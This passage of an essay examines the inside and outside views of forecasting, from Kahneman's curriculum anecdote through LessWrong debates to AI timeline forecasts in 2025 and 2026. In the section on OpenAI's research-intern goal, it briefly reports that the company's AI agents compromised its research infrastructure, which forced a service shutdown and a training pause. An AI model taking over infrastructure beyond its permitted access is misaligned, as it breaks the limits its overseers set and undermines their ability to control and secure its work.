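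Fox is also a counterexample to one step in Flyvbjerg's argument. He was a specialist with years of experience and no apparent reason to lie, yet he had not learned from the failures he knew about. Experts' repeated errors therefore don't prove that they were lying, although the transport planners may have been.

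## What has the story contributed to arguments about when advanced AI will arrive?

AI forecasters often talk about the inside view and the outside view, but few mention the curriculum team. Their forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability are called AI timelines. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, though definitions vary by author.

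### Two posts from 2007

On 17 September 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the dangers of advanced AI, published two blog posts about forecasting. One of them, "Kahneman's Planning Anecdote", tells the story almost entirely by quoting Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 article, and does not mention AI. Both posts are now on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The forum's reference page *Inside/Outside View* lists the anecdote post with 41 points and 8 comments, and the other post with 234 points and 44 comments.

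In the companion post, *Planning Fallacy* (2007), Yudkowsky advised readers to ask how long similar projects had taken and to accept the answer, however long it sounded. One of his examples was a group of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked about similar past work, the students said they had finished that one day before the deadline too.

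He recommended this only for work "broadly similar" to a set of past projects. He also thought it would help with personal plans and some small organizational ones, but not with "messes on the scale of the Denver International Airport", which opened 16 months late and $2 billion over budget. The limit on size was probably too strict, since planners of large transport projects use reference classes. The limit on similarity is harder to avoid and matters more for AGI.

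When Yudkowsky applied the distinction between the inside and outside views to AI in 2010, he used the students as an example and left out the curriculum team. Later arguments about AI timelines also tend to use the distinction without the story, so the story seems to have contributed mainly the terms.

### Reference class tennis

The economist Robin Hanson argued that people should forecast the distant future from a class of similar past cases, and he chose the rare occasions when growth sped up sharply. By his figures, the number of human hunters doubled about every 230,000 years, the number of farmers doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Including an earlier jump from the growth of animal brains, each new era grew between 60 and 270 times as fast as the one before. Hanson concluded that the next era's economy might double every week or two.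 He was forecasting how fast the economy would grow after the change came, and three jumps of very different sizes are not much evidence for that forecast.

A LessWrong user called taw put belief in a coming AI revolution in another reference class, "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". Taw said none of those beliefs had ever come true.

Yudkowsky replied to both in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He called the exchange of rival reference classes "reference class tennis". If he had to choose a class, he wrote, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and with the shift from evolution to human design, and predict that anyone who expected things to go on much as before would look far too conservative. Whatever happened, one side could say afterwards that it had resembled their class.

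He also questioned whether the experiments supported such a broad use of the outside view. A student who has repeatedly finished homework one day before the deadline will probably do so again. One can reasonably ignore the student's explanation of why this time is different, because the assignments are alike and there are plenty of earlier ones to look at. But it doesn't follow that the changes in growth rate brought by agriculture and industry are a reason to ignore arguments about how self-improving AI would work.

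The curriculum project falls between these examples. The teams Fox recalled did the same kind of work as Kahneman's, but there may have been only a few of them.

Hanson answered that he had never tried to end the discussion and had written far more about AI than that one projection. He saw the outside and inside views as ends of a scale. At the outside end, people reason from surface features of known value, and at the inside end they make longer chains of inference from concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement". He wanted to know how reliable those concepts had been when others used them. The question is reasonable, but choosing a reference class still requires someone to judge which surface features matter.

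Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, proposed in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) that people use several reference classes, combine several models, and say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". In one of his examples, engineers' detailed knowledge of transistors gave a better warning than a long trend did. The speed of individual computer processors had risen for decades, but the trend broke down around 2004. Industry roadmaps had included warnings that speeds might reach a limit between 2003 and 2005 because electric current was leaking from ever smaller transistors. However, the same roadmaps still contained speed targets that turned out to be far too high.

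Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became one of the best-known AI forecasters, wanted to drop the terms "inside view" and "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he listed things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. People had described one forecasting model as both an inside view and an outside view. Kokotajlo worried that people trusted the other methods because reference classes had a good reputation. He quoted the 1993 article's definition of the outside view, but not the story from the same article.

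Two reviewers on the forum partly disagreed with him. One thought the distinction was too useful to give up and would only have asked people to be more precise about what they meant. The other thought that looking for patterns and reasoning about mechanisms were different activities, and that "outside" and "inside" were good names for them. Both agreed that the label doesn't show how good a forecast is.

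### Should forecasts of early AGI be stretched?

The story suggests an argument for longer timelines, based on the planning fallacy. Some forecasts of early AGI come from the companies trying to build it, and other forecasters rely on what those companies report, so one should assume that AGI will take longer than they expect. Kokotajlo gave the example of a forecaster who feels that things generally take longer than people think, doubles the estimate, and admits that he should look for data.

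How much the outside view lengthens a forecast depends heavily on which data are used. The psychology students in Buehler and colleagues' thesis study took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. Fox's curriculum teams took about four times as long as Kahneman's team expected to take. A forecast of AGI in three years would become about five years with the students' ratio and 12 with the curriculum teams'. Neither group was doing anything like AI research, so there is no good reason to prefer one ratio to the other.

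The planning fallacy is about people's own projects, but most AI forecasters are observers of other people's. The observers in Buehler and colleagues' experiment predicted completion times that were too late on average. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2010 post described the outside view as deliberately ignoring some evidence to make up for flaws in human reasoning. If a forecaster doesn't have the flaw, ignoring the evidence only makes the forecast worse. Observers can still pick up a planner's optimism from the planner's reports, but in that case they should check those reports. Stretching every forecast by the same amount would be a crude substitute.

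### No finished project to count

No team is known to have built AGI, so forecasters have no record of how long it takes, whereas Fox could name several teams that had produced a curriculum.

In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky called some forecasts "essentially unique" because there is little or no relevant information about similar cases. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia. In such cases, they wrote, the expert has to rely on what is known about the case itself. Forecasting the date of AGI seems similar to forecasting the date of a leukemia cure.

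Their suggestion to forecast overruns instead of costs partly solves this problem, because projects that use different technologies can still be compared by how realistic their planners were. The equivalent for AI would be to compare past predictions with what happened.

Past predictions of AGI are a poor reference class for judging current ones. Until AGI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed will have failed, even if AGI is only a year away. Predictions of smaller steps in AI are more informative, since some of them can come true on time.

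Kahneman and Tversky thought that information about other cases gave "some protection against completely unrealistic predictions", even when the reference class had to be chosen by judgment, though it did not guarantee an accurate forecast. This is the best argument for using a rough class for AGI. Forecasters can use it to keep in mind that new technologies run into trouble nobody had planned for, and to avoid putting nearly all their confidence in a single year.

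A rough reference class is a weaker safeguard in forecasting AGI than Fox's was for the curriculum project. None of the teams Fox recalled had finished in less than seven years, and no class proposed for AGI has a minimum like that. A rough class may justify a wider range of dates, but without such a minimum it can't rule out an early one.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Recent arguments for later dates still use the term "outside view" loosely. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about two and a half years. The forecasting company FutureSearch described its objections to the scenario as "more of an 'outside view'" because they didn't depend on exactly how AI improves. One objection was that companies might put commercial products ahead of building AI for their own research. That may be a good objection, but by Kahneman's definition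 it belongs to the inside view, because it concerns a specific way the scenario could go wrong.

Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he explained that he preferred the later of two colleagues' forecasts partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons". He also left room for very late dates in deference to some smart people who thought them possible.

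Alexander did use a reference class to forecast how long AGI would take to spread through the economy. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. Kahneman would have called the 20 years a baseline prediction. Alexander shortened it to a median of ten years for AI because early AI had spread faster than early computers.

The colleagues Alexander mentioned work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, which includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had.

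Two months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first year with events. Measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At those rates, the scenario's steps would take about 1.5 or 1.3 times as long as predicted. Lengthening the timeline modestly would have made it more accurate, but multiplying it by four, as the results from Fox's teams would suggest, would have been much too pessimistic.

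The forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in August.

Less than three months after that, the group shortened its forecasts sharply. METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup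 by November. The forecasters had expected progress to come later than it did, which is the opposite of the error the planning fallacy would have produced.

All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The estimate draws on several methods:

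| What the method extends or fits | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Workers' reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| The research speedup gained per point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
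| The group's full model, fitted to the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The forecast dates are fairly close together, but so were the estimates on Kahneman's blackboard, which all rested on the same assumption. The methods in the table use different measurements, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the team's was. But most of them extend recent progress, and several rely on figures from the same company. If that progress slows, they could all be wrong.

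By Kahneman's definition these forecasts are largely inside views, since they start from the progress of the case at hand, but that doesn't make them bad forecasts. AI research has a reason to speed up that the textbook team lacked, because AI systems now help to build their successors, whereas finished chapters don't help to write the next ones. The research may also get harder as it goes on, as the textbook did. OpenAI warned in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' effort as automation progressed, and that a shortage of computing power could also limit progress. Judging how much these bottlenecks will matter requires evidence about AI research, which the history of curriculum projects doesn't provide.

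Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he pointed out that small changes in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can move the forecast date a lot. He told people to prepare both for very fast progress in 2027 and for the possibility that the decisive changes come later.

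### A laboratory's forecast of its own work

When an AI company sets dates for its own research, the parallel to the curriculum team's estimates is closer than when an outsider forecasts AGI. OpenAI set such dates in October 2025. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said in a livestream that it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. He gave March 2028 as the date for "a legitimate AI researcher".

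OpenAI reached the first goal on time. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labor. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

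The plan met its date despite an unexpected interruption. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it placed further restrictions on its new Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Computing power for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models. Kahneman's team had no comparable way to keep working when illness or bureaucracy delayed it.

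This is a clear case of AI developers meeting a date they set for themselves, but it is only partly comparable to the textbook project. "Intern-level" is less definite than a finished draft. As Gear Live (2026) pointed out, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. Altman had called the date plausible without saying it was his best estimate. He was also speaking in public, where a company can choose a target it is fairly sure of meeting, while Kahneman's team wrote their estimates on private slips. One success over 11 months doesn't show how often laboratories meet their dates, or whether OpenAI will meet the harder goal for March 2028.

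Anthropic has made a bolder forecast, that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by an analyst at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts the chance at around 6%. The analyst gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but wished it had defined the outcome more precisely and predicted intermediate steps that people could check.
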